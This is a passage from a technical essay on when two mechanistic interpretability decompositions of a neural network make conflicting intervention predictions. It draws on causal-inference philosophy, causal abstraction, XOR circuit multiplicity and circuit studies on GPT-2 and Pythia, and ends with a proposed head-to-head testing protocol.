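| Re-encode and carry the remainder | 0.71, 0 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a tolerance of 0.5, the same two dictionaries, applied to the same network, conflict under one rule and agree under the other.

It isn't obvious which rule is better. Re-encoding tests what the features imply by themselves, but B's users may have meant their features to describe only ordinary activations, and $(0, 1)$ isn't one. Carrying the remainder gives the right answer whatever the dictionary contains, because the reconstruction and the remainder always add up to the altered vector. Even a dictionary with no features would predict 1, since all of $(0, 1)$ would go into the remainder. Computing the remainder's effect on the output requires the original network's weights, so that part of the prediction doesn't really come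 from the dictionary.

A researcher could carry the remainder and report how much of the predicted change passes through it. In the example, the output falls by 3, with 2 from weakening $B_1$ and 1 from the error term, so B's features account for two thirds of the effect. With the empty dictionary, the whole effect passes through the error term. If the researcher sets a limit on the error term's share beforehand, a dictionary that exceeds it counts as making no prediction rather than a correct one.

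Another rule keeps the error term at its value from the original run. Since B reconstructs $(1, 1)$ exactly, that value is zero here, and the prediction is 2 again. This rule corrects for what the dictionary missed before the intervention, but not for what it misses about the change. A further rule allows $B_2$ a strength of $-0.71$, which reproduces $(0, 1)$ exactly and gives a prediction of 1. But B's encoder never produces a negative strength, so this prediction extends B's formula to a case that no ordinary input could have confirmed.

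### Total cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines described a version of this problem. They pointed out that how an experimenter sets a variable to a value often matters, though theories of intervention usually assume it doesn't. Their example is total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. In their made-up numbers, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it. When total cholesterol is set to a medium level, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is high and HDL is low, but 0.1 if LDL is low and HDL is high. The rate in their untreated population works out to about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium can either raise or lower the risk. They call a manipulation ambiguous if the value it sets doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes.

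Like total cholesterol, the strength of $B_1$ depends only on a sum, in this case the sum of the vector's two entries. Setting the strength to 0.71 could therefore mean using $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ or $(0.5, 0.5)$, for which the network outputs 1, 3 and 2 respectively. Someone who predicts 2 and someone who predicts 3 may have different vectors in mind.

For questions about an ambiguous manipulation, Spirtes and Scheines consider giving the whole range of possible effects, assigning probabilities to the underlying values, or answering "can't tell". They warn against giving a single value from the range without indicating that others were possible. A randomized trial of total cholesterol would give this kind of answer, because nobody could tell from its results that they depended on how the drug worked. An ablation experiment can go wrong in the same way if the researchers report only that they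 removed a feature.

Ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In another of their examples, heart disease depends only on the total, so every way of reaching a medium level gives a probability of 0.3. They call such an effect determinate. If the network's output were $2h_1 + 2h_2$, all three vectors above would give 2, so the effect would also be determinate. An intervention can have a determinate effect on one output and not on another, so a researcher has to check each output being compared.

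Features that overlap make even ordinary ablation ambiguous. In the earlier worked example, a dictionary wrote the activation $(5, 4)$ as 5 times the slanted direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ plus 2 times the horizontal direction $(1, 0)$. To remove the slanted feature, a researcher can subtract its contribution, which leaves $(2, 0)$. A researcher can also remove everything along the slanted direction, which leaves $(1.28, -0.96)$. This removes 6.2 times the direction instead of 5, because the horizontal feature also points partly that way. The output $3h_1 + h_2$ is 6 after the first operation and 2.88 after the second. If the features were at right angles, the two operations would be the same.

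The two edited vectors differ by 1.2 times the slanted direction. So if the output is a linear function of the activation, the choice between the two operations matters exactly when moving along that direction changes the output.

### Choosing the variables

In the cholesterol case, the obvious remedy is to measure the two kinds separately instead of using total cholesterol. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, treats the choice of variables as a general problem. Many methods of causal inference give different conclusions about the same system when researchers describe it with different variables. He thinks a set of variables is better if researchers can manipulate each one independently and if the relations between them stay stable as circumstances change. In his view, once the goal is causal explanation, the system determines which variables serve it well, so causal claims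 are not a matter of taste.

In one of his cases, a train can reach a station by either of two tracks. If a single variable records which track the train takes, the train arrives whatever the variable's value. If each track has its own variable and the left track's variable is held at "not used", the arrival depends on the right track's variable. Some methods for identifying the cause of a particular event therefore count the right track as a cause in the second description but not in the first.

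Features could raise a similar problem. One decomposition might have a single signed strength for sentiment, positive for praise and negative for complaint, while another has separate features for praise and complaint. The second has a state the first seems to lack, with both features fully on. Whether this is a real difference depends on the directions of the two features. If they are exact opposites, they cancel, and turning both on produces the same activation as turning both off. If they aren't, turning both on creates an activation that the single strength can't describe, so the first decomposition either needs an error term or makes no prediction. Writing the intervention as a change in activations quickly shows which case applies.

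Interventionism may not determine which variables to use. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's 2003 theory lacks effective constraints on variable choice, so it either cannot justify preferring high-level explanations to low-level ones or favours the high-level ones too strongly. If she is right, the rule for choosing a common vocabulary has to come from outside interventionism. But the criterion for conflict requires only a description of the intervention that both sides can translate, not the best variables, and the original model's activations are usually enough for that.

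*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* distinguishes cases in which the effect of interest is ill-defined from cases in which the intervention is a poor way to identify that effect. "Ablate the deception feature and see whether the model becomes honest" could have both problems. Specifying the edit more precisely would settle which vector to use, but we would still need to define which outputs count as honest.

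### Features that cannot change alone

A precise instruction for an intervention can still change several variables at once. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that fat-handed interventions are unavoidable when one variable describes a whole and others describe its parts.

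Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. During the folding, potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops and their tissue collapses. Suppose a botanist touches the plant to see how the folding affects the cells. The touch must change at least one of these processes in the cells, because the folding can't change unless they do. But the folding consists of these processes and so, on the usual view, doesn't cause them. The touch must therefore affect the cells by a route that bypasses the folding. Woodward's conditions forbid this, so under them touching the plant isn't an intervention on the folding with respect to the cells.

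Woodward later added an exemption for variables related in this way. Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the amended theory makes the whole and its parts causes of each other, and they add a condition about time to prevent this. They also think a single experiment can't show that the folding consists of what happens in the cells, since the touch might affect the two separately. The better evidence is that nobody ever finds a way to change the folding without also changing what happens in the cells.

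A feature's strength is related to the neurons as the folding is to the cells, but researchers can read the relation from the encoder's formula instead of inferring it from a series of failed experiments.

Overlap between features in the same dictionary is a different matter, since another edit can sometimes avoid the side effect. A feature's reading is the extent of the activation along that feature's direction. Steering along $(0.6, 0.8)$ with strength 10 adds $(6, 8)$ to the activation, which also raises the reading along $(1, 0)$ by 6. Adding $(0, 12.5)$ instead raises the reading along $(0.6, 0.8)$ by the same 10 and leaves the reading along $(1, 0)$ unchanged. If the dictionary also has a feature along $(0, 1)$, however, this edit raises its reading by 12.5. No edit can then change the reading along $(0.6, 0.8)$ alone, because only a change of zero leaves the other two readings as they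 were.

Real dictionaries usually have many more features than the layer has dimensions, so this is the normal case. If the directions the encoder uses for all the other features span the space, every edit to the activation changes at least one of their readings. Thresholds reduce the problem because a feature whose reading is well below zero stays off after a small edit, so the list of active features may change only slightly. But a prediction based on one feature's change alone will often be wrong even if the dictionary is good. Each side should instead compute all its feature strengths after the edit and predict the output from those.

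### Why translation rules need limits

The translation rules so far have been simple, using an encoder with or without an error term. The results of Sutter and colleagues show the danger of trying to improve on these rules by training a flexible function to translate between the network and a decomposition.

Causal abstraction is a framework for deciding whether a network implements a given algorithm. The algorithm is a diagram of intermediate values, each computed from earlier ones. A map from the network's states to the algorithm's states determines which intervention on the network corresponds to which intervention on the algorithm. If an intervention has no match, the correspondence is undefined for it, which this report calls silence.

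To find a match, researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activation into a list of new variables of the same length. Separate groups of these variables represent separate values in the algorithm. To intervene on one value, a researcher applies the map to the activation, replaces that value's group with the same group from another prompt, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. The intervention succeeds if the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does under the same substitution. The share of interventions that succeed is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

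Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, it can always achieve perfect accuracy under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to match the order of steps in the algorithm.
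5. The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for input-restricted interventions. Roughly, this works because the map can distinguish inputs by their activations. When a researcher combines groups of variables from two prompts, the combination usually corresponds to no ordinary input, so the map can send it to whichever activation leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

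Although Sutter and colleagues don't say so, the theorem implies that two decompositions that amount to different algorithms for the same task can never conflict if each side may choose any translation rule. Each side can choose a rule under which its decomposition correctly predicts the network's answer for every intervention that has a translation. If an intervention has a translation in both decompositions, both predictions are correct, so they agree. Otherwise, at least one decomposition makes no prediction.

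The experiments suggest that this risk isn't only theoretical. In one task, a small three-layer network received two pairs of vectors and had to determine whether the pairs either both matched or both didn't. Sutter and colleagues tried to align it with algorithms that first check whether one or both pairs match. Accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but not with non-linear ones. The linear result alone might suggest that the layer no longer held the relevant information in a usable form. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

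They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, where a model must complete a sentence such as "Ann and Ben found a mango, and Ben gave it to" with "Ann". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. The algorithm they tried to align with the models uses the order of the names to pick its answer. Non-linear maps aligned it perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size, but alignment accuracy was lower for the two small models after full training. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect alignment accuracy throughout training, though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's task performance much more closely.

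A third algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for it. Either way, a perfect map may exist but be hard to find. For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues also trained and tested a map on different names, and it failed on the new ones. A rule that memorizes which activation goes with which answer should fail this way, so testing on new inputs is a useful check on any translation rule.

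Restricting the rule to linear functions seems to leave room for real differences. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of their algorithms sort the list first, and two count instead. They made 100 variants of each and tested how well linear transformations could turn one model's activations into another's. Similarity (from 0 to 1) averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is only indirect evidence, because the method compares separate models rather than two decompositions of one model, but it shows that a linear comparison can tell algorithms apart even when all the models solve the task.

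A linear rule still assumes that the network encodes information linearly. Some evidence suggests that networks encode certain concepts non-linearly, and a linear rule could produce a false conflict about these. It could also make the opposite error and miss a real conflict. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps sometimes reached higher accuracy than the network itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and in other cases some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

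For learned dictionaries, a natural restriction is to require each one to use its own encoder unchanged. The encoder was trained to reconstruct activations, without any data on the results of interventions, so this removes most of the freedom to fit a translation rule to those results. As a further check, a researcher can apply the same procedure to a network with random weights. If the predictions are equally good there, the translation probably accounts for their accuracy.

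The researcher still has to choose what to do with the remainder, and it is best to do so before seeing any results, or to report the comparison under more than one rule. In the two-dictionary example, the dictionaries agree about ablating $A_2$ under both rules. They conflict over $A_1$ only when the researcher drops the remainder, so this conflict is weak evidence that they disagree about the network.

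## Whether decompositions can conflict while predicting the same effects

By the intervention criterion, two decompositions that predict the same effects don't conflict, however different their parts look. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard. It treats an explanation of a network as an algorithm plus a map of where the network carries out each step. It calls two explanations with the same explanatory goal and simplification strategy incompatible if they differ in the algorithm or its location, even if all their predictions agree.

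The conditions on goal and strategy rule out merely apparent disagreements. An explanation of how a model copies names doesn't compete with an explanation of how it counts, and a description of every neuron doesn't compete with a rough sketch of the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues argue that when goal and strategy match, a different algorithm or location means different internal representations and causal pathways from input to output.

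There is a good case for saying that two decompositions conflict when they describe different algorithms, even if they predict the same effects. Two accounts of a burglary may fit all the evidence that anyone will ever find, but if the burglar climbs through a window in one and uses a key in the other, at most one is true. Similarly, a network carries out one particular computation, so an explanation that gives the wrong algorithm is wrong even if no experiment exposes the mistake. People also often ask for an explanation because they want to know how a model reached its answer, and a researcher with thousands of incompatible but equally well-supported explanations doesn't know how it did.

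### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible part of the network with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations. This gave 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. In the algorithm-first search, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values, scoring each placement by interchange-intervention accuracy. After setting aside any mapping covered by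 a broader one, they found 159 minimal mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

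Méloux and colleagues consider most of the explanations in the XOR example incompatible. Under the intervention criterion, some pairs conflict and others don't, as a few cases from the paper's appendix show. (The cases come from the paper, but the comparisons of their predictions don't.)

The appendix covers another XOR network of the same size. Two of the algorithms that fit it are

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lnot\big((A \land B) \lor \lnot(A \lor B)\big)$$

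The algorithms "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)" fit the same pair of neurons. A neuron that stands for "not both" in one stands for "both" in the other, so the algorithms differ only in which state of each neuron is labeled 1. No intervention could distinguish them, and it's hard to see how they conflict, so the stricter standard seems too strict here.

In another case, two interpretations of one circuit differ only in the gate at the output neuron, which takes input from two earlier neurons, $r$ and $s$. In interpretation 1, the output is 1 whenever $r$ is 0. In interpretation 2, it is 1 only if $r$ is 0 and $s$ is 1.

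| Inputs | $r$ | $s$ | Output in interpretation 1 | Output in interpretation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none (needs an intervention) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No ordinary input produces the last row, but a researcher can create it by running the circuit with exactly one input at 1 and patching in the value of $s$ from a run where both are 1. Interpretation 1 then predicts an output of 1 and interpretation 2 predicts 0, so they conflict, and a single patch would show that at least one is wrong. Both counted as valid only because the search matched gates to activations from ordinary data. Experiments that nobody has tried yet could therefore distinguish some of the enormous number of interpretations the search counted.

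Another interpretation differs from interpretation 1 only in how $s$ responds to a combination of earlier values that never occurs naturally. In both interpretations the output depends only on $r$, so they predict the same output under every intervention on these neurons. Their predictions for $s$ still differ, and a researcher could test them by creating the missing combination and measuring $s$. The two interpretations don't conflict under the earlier definition, which compares only outputs, but they do if we also compare predictions about the activations of internal parts. Including those predictions is probably the better choice for questions about mechanism.

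### One value in two places

Decompositions look most contradictory when they place the same value in different neurons, but they conflict only if the network holds a single copy of that value. In the appendix network, one mapping places "at least one input is 1" in the first neuron of the first hidden layer, while another places it in the third. Both place "not both" in the second neuron, and both have a perfect score. The two mappings can both be correct if the first and third neurons each hold a copy of the value.

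In a made-up network with two binary inputs, neurons $u$ and $v$ are each 1 when at least one input is 1, and neuron $w$ counts the inputs that are 1. The network outputs 1 if $u + v - w$ is greater than 0, so it computes XOR. According to account U, $u$ carries "at least one", $w$ carries "not both", and the output is 1 when both conditions hold. Account V is the same except that $v$ carries "at least one" instead of $u$.

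With inputs 0 and 1, the sum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the output is 1. If a researcher patches $u$ with its value from a run where both inputs are 0, the sum falls to 0 and the output becomes 0, as account U predicts. Patching $v$ instead has the same effect, as account V predicts. Every other single patch of $u$ or $v$ also matches the prediction of that neuron's account, so both accounts get perfect scores.

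Account V makes no prediction about patching $u$ unless its defenders add the claim that only $v$ carries the value. With that claim, it predicts that patching $u$ leaves the output at 1, which conflicts with account U's prediction of 0. Patching $u$ does give 0, so account V is wrong if it includes the claim. By the same reasoning, account U is wrong if its defenders claim that only $u$ carries the value. Without these claims, the accounts are partial descriptions of the network and are compatible.

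Joint patches show this directly. Suppose the researcher starts with both inputs at 0, so that all three neurons are 0, and patches $u$ and $w$ together from a run with one input at 1, which gives $(u, v, w) = (1, 0, 1)$. In account U, "at least one" and "not both" are now both true, so account U predicts an output of 1. The actual output is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. Patching only $v$ to 0 in the run with one input at 1 gives the same three values, and account V correctly predicts 0 for that patch.

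The argument doesn't depend on the made-up formula, because when a layer has only three neurons, the joint patch and the single patch always lead to the same state. If both placements have perfect scores on single patches, each must fail on a joint patch. Méloux and colleagues define interchange-intervention accuracy by patching one value at a time, so their scores don't cover joint patches. For this pair in their appendix, the perfect scores imply that joint patches would rule out both accounts as complete descriptions.

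They suggest a remedy based on full causal abstraction, which requires an account to cover all of the network's states and a causal justification for leaving out any component. The accuracy score alone doesn't enforce either requirement.

The 85 circuits raise the same issue about completeness. The evidence for each circuit is that the network still computes XOR after the researcher removes everything outside it. These are 85 true predictions about 85 different ablations, so they can't contradict each other. A conflict would arise if someone called one of the circuits *the* circuit and inferred that removing any part of it would break the network. If another circuit works without that part, this gives a reason to doubt the inference but doesn't quite refute it, because the other circuit was tested with everything outside it removed, not just that part.

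### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but two studies from 2026 compared many circuits for the same task. They appear to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the inputs and kept the method fixed. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, and the model should continue with D. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total. Their extraction method deletes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt hardly changes the model's output.

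The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits implement the same computation. They use the term "phantom specialization" for the misleading appearance that the models process rare words by a separate mechanism. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Patching activations between bands also showed that the internal representations were interchangeable. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also supported their conclusion.

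A test may find no difference because it is too weak to detect one, so the study also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same pipeline detected the difference. It could still miss small effects. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an accuracy advantage had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The study didn't examine specialization at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

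Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, instead varied the method while keeping the model (GPT-2 Small) and the task (indirect object identification) fixed. Mahale planned a grid covering seven choices that a competent analyst has to make, including the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the size threshold. One discovery method crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

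A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, and 73% of circuit pairs produced different statements. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common (28%) attributed it to late layers. Part of this variation came from circuit size, but when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the layers named still differed in 27% of pairs.

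Mahale also tested whether the method merely samples from a set of interchangeable circuits, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest. If so, different circuits should succeed on the same examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but circuits with their accuracy would agree almost that often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't functionally interchangeable.

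This isn't strong evidence against phantom specialization. About a third of Mahale's circuits contained just 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% as circuits grew. Circuits that are right half the time may mostly be picking between two names at random, so we shouldn't expect their successes to match. Mahale's discovery methods also come from a gradient-based family that Bayat Makou and colleagues tried and rejected. In their models above 160 million parameters, a leading method of this type recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, versus 79–99% for their chosen method at the same circuit size. The low kappa is more informative for Mahale's largest circuits, which answered most examples correctly but didn't fail on the same ones.

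More basically, this kappa can't show a conflict because running a circuit by itself means ablating everything else, so two circuits correspond to two different ablations of GPT-2. One network can give different results under different ablations, so a conflict requires different predictions about the same ablation. Circuits found with zero ablation and circuits found with patched values are also based on different interventions, and the combination of ablation type and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size.

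Mahale says that the statements about early and late layers contradict each other. They are compatible if they only describe where most of a circuit's components are, because they then describe two circuits. They conflict if each means that the behaviour depends on the layers it names and not on the others, which could be tested by corrupting the late layers. A regulator would probably read them this second way, so the worry about filing them is reasonable even though the study doesn't establish a conflict about mechanisms. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M.

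### When two interpretations are equivalent

Structural overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits give the same explanation. Sun and Toneva instead define equivalence formally. In their definition, a network implements an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes the network under some permitted map, and two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement each.

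Exact equivalence is rare in practice, so they define an approximate version. Let $\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1)$ be the set of implementations of interpretation $A_1$ under the permitted maps $\Pi_1$, and likewise for $A_2$. The interpretations are $\varepsilon$-equivalent if

$$d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\ \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big) < \varepsilon$$

Here $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other.

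For the XOR examples, this gives the same results as the intervention criterion. "At least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)" are equivalent if the maps are allowed to swap the labels 0 and 1. The interpretations with different output gates aren't equivalent, because a network can respond to the unusual combination of $r$ and $s$ as one interpretation predicts but not as the other does.

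Two accounts can be non-equivalent without conflicting when one is more detailed than the other. "This network computes XOR" has far more implementations than any account of individual gates, so the two aren't equivalent, but they don't conflict. Non-equivalence therefore can't replace conflicting intervention predictions as the test of incompatibility. Sun and Toneva accept that equivalence depends on the chosen level of abstraction and argue that definitions without this dependence give pathological results.

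They estimate equivalence without writing out the algorithms. They perturb components outside a model's circuit to create new implementations, then check whether representations from two models are harder to tell apart than expected if the algorithms differed. On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This fits earlier studies, which found a different circuit in each family. But the procedure requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and Mahale's results suggest that, for this task, the answer depends heavily on the method used to identify them.

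### Two ways to multiply

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network for which a cross-layer transcoder matches the network's behaviour but replaces a multi-step computation with single steps. Jacob Drori commented on an earlier version that, for him, faithfulness is about generalization outside the usual distribution. Georg Lange, one of the researchers behind the work, replied that two models might both multiply any two numbers correctly but use different methods. One might add $x$ to itself $y$ times, while the other uses the method children learn at school. Their outputs would match on every input, so Lange considers faithfulness a stronger claim than generalization. Drori didn't want to argue about the definition, but said he cares about unfaithfulness only as far as it causes wrong predictions about unusual inputs.

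Lange is right that the procedures differ. But his example holds only the outputs fixed for every input and lets the internal computation vary, so it isn't a case of two accounts with the same intervention predictions.

Suppose a network is computing $23 \times 14$ and keeps the number 23 in a vector that later layers read. (This example is made up too.) On one account, each layer adds 23 to a running total, 14 times in all. On the other, the network first computes $23 \times 4 = 92$ in one step, then $23 \times 10 = 230$ in another, and adds the results. Now a researcher replaces the stored 23 with 10 partway through. If the network has already made $k$ additions, repeated addition predicts

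$$23k + 10(14 - k) = 140 + 13k$$

| When the researcher swaps 23 for 10 | Repeated addition | School method |
|---|---|---|
| before any step | 140 | 140 |
| after 4 additions, or after the first product | 192 | 192 |
| after 9 additions | 257 | 192 or 322 |
| after all steps | 322 | 322 |

Depending on the timing, repeated addition allows 15 different answers, while the school method allows only three. The two accounts agree on every input and on some interventions, but conflict on most other interventions.

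Drori's standard is therefore weaker than the intervention criterion. An unusual input has to pass through the whole network from the beginning, whereas a patch can change a value in the middle. In practice, though, Drori's test may detect more differences than Lange's example suggests, because a real network has a fixed number of layers. A 20-layer network that does one addition per layer can't multiply by 50, so an unusual input would reveal the procedure.

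Someone who will only use a model unmodified could reasonably stop there, but someone who plans to edit it can't, because an edit is an intervention on the intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position, on which an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it supports prediction and control. Explanations can still differ in ways that this position treats as unimportant.

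It is harder to say how the two accounts would differ if they also agreed about every intermediate step. Olah (2025), in the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, also illustrates the problem with algorithms that give the same results, in this case for sorting, and remarks that forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step would probably force them to be the same algorithm. This seems right for multiplication. If the running total is 23, 46, 69 and so on, and every change to it has the effect that repeated addition predicts, then the claim that the network really uses the school method no longer means anything.

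The agreement holds only at the level of detail of the steps. If "compute $23 \times 4$" counts as one step, the network may carry it out by repeated addition, and the coarse account makes no prediction about a swap partway through. The school method is then a correct summary of a repeated-addition network, as long as nobody claims that the step has no parts. Two accounts that match after each step may still differ within a step, and intervening there can reveal the difference.

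Olah separates mechanistic faithfulness from simplicity. For example, many separate features might accurately approximate values that lie on a smooth curve, but a single curved feature might describe them better. In Olah's view, a failure of simplicity makes a model harder to understand, but researchers can still learn true things from the account. Much of the remaining difference between accounts with identical predictions is probably of this kind. One account is easier to use or extends more naturally to other networks, which is a good reason to prefer it but not to call the other false.

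### Springs, absolute rest and underdetermination

Méloux and colleagues compare their results to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. The two formulations make identical predictions but, as Méloux and colleagues put it, posit different underlying entities. They give this as an example of contrastive underdetermination, where the evidence supports rival theories equally well. If the two formulations really are rivals, theories can conflict without differing in any prediction, and the criterion is too permissive because it would count them as compatible.

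A mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ shows what the difference amounts to. The Lagrangian uses the position $x$ and the velocity $v$, and the Hamiltonian uses the position and the momentum $p$:

$$L = \tfrac12 m v^2 - \tfrac12 k x^2, \qquad\qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 k x^2$$

Both formulations give the same equation of motion, with acceleration $-(k/m)x$. They also predict the same effects of interventions. A kick that raises the velocity by 2 raises the momentum by $2m$, and the resulting motion is the same in both. Replacing the spring with a stiffer one increases $k$ in both. The rule $p = mv$ translates between them, much as a change of basis did between neurons and rotated features in an earlier example.

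The formulations seem to agree on everything about the spring. Whether velocity or momentum is more fundamental may be a meaningful question, but it isn't about what causes the mass to move as it does. The comparison fits the two XOR algorithms that differ only in their labels, but not the interpretations with different output gates, because those interpretations predict different results for the same patch.

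Newton's physics provides a better counterexample. Newton believed in absolute space, so for him the solar system is either at rest or moving. His laws imply that no experiment could reveal which, because a steady motion shared by everything has no effect on how things move relative to each other. "The solar system is at rest" and "the solar system is moving at 5 metres per second" contradict each other if absolute space exists, but they make the same predictions about every push and collision. Two theories can therefore be inconsistent even if they make the same predictions about interventions, so the criterion can't be a general definition of inconsistency.

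Networks allow far fewer such cases, because a researcher can read every weight and activation, whereas absolute velocity would be a hidden quantity. If two decompositions disagree about the value of a neuron, the researcher can measure it. But nobody can directly read the meaning of a part, and the criterion doesn't settle disputes about meaning, such as the earlier one over deception and fiction.

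Decompositions are underdetermined by the tests run so far much more often than by every possible test. The XOR study mostly shows the first kind of underdetermination, because its searches relied on ordinary inputs and single patches. Further interventions would rule out some of the candidates, but nobody can try every intervention in a large network. With $n$ parts, there are $2^n - 1$ ways to choose which parts to ablate, and for 300 parts this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Méloux and colleagues also point to proofs that many questions in interpretability are computationally hard. Two decompositions may therefore make conflicting predictions about an intervention that no one ever finds.

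### The charge of verificationism

A critic might object that the criterion is verificationist. Verificationism, which the logical positivists defended in the 1920s and 1930s, holds roughly that a factual statement has meaning only if some observation could confirm or disconfirm it. Few philosophers accept it today. It casts doubt on whether ordinary claims have meaning, such as a claim about what a particular dinosaur ate one morning, and the principle itself doesn't seem to meet its own standard for meaning.

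Two decompositions conflict if their predictions differ for some intervention in the family, even if it involves 300 parts and nobody would ever think to try it or be able to observe the result. Under the criterion, claims about a network can be true and meaningful without having consequences for interventions, but a difference over such claims is not a causal disagreement. This depends on Woodward's account of causation. A process theorist, who thinks causes involve a physical connection, could accept the predictions and still see a causal disagreement. For that disagreement to concern the network, however, the theorist would have to say which physical connection the two decompositions describe differently, and the network's code already lists all the connections.

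The objection is stronger against a researcher who finds no difference in a long series of single ablations and concludes that the two decompositions are the same theory. The results support only the weaker claim that the decompositions do not conflict causally over the tested interventions.

Verificationism also had trouble because researchers can rarely test a hypothesis alone. An astronomer who fails to see a predicted planet can blame the theory, the telescope or the weather. Similarly, a decomposition's predictions depend on the translation rule as well as the features, so when a prediction fails, the decomposition's defenders can blame the rule and replace it. The test therefore compares pairs of a decomposition and a rule. Replacing the rule creates a new pair, which needs a new test on interventions that were not used to choose the rule.

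## How to run a head-to-head test on the original model

A head-to-head test applies a set of interventions to the original model and compares the results with the predictions of two decompositions, each with its own translation rule. There is no standard protocol. The one proposed below combines practices from interpretability research with older work on choosing experiments.

1. Fix the original model, the sites of the interventions, the prompts and the output measure.
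2. Write down the intervention family, including the value that replaces anything ablated, and each side's translation rule.
3. Have each side state an error bound for its predictions. The tolerance is the sum of the two bounds.
4. Compute both sides' predictions for every candidate intervention.
5. Pick the interventions on which the predictions differ most, relative to each side's known error.
6. Run these on the original model, and compare the results with the predictions and with simple baselines such as "no effect".
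7. Sort the results into one side right, both right, both wrong, or one side silent.

The predictions have to come before the runs because it is usually easy to adjust a translation rule until it fits a known result. They also have to be about the original model, but researchers often compute them inside a substitute network, which adds its own errors.

### The ablation value is part of the prediction

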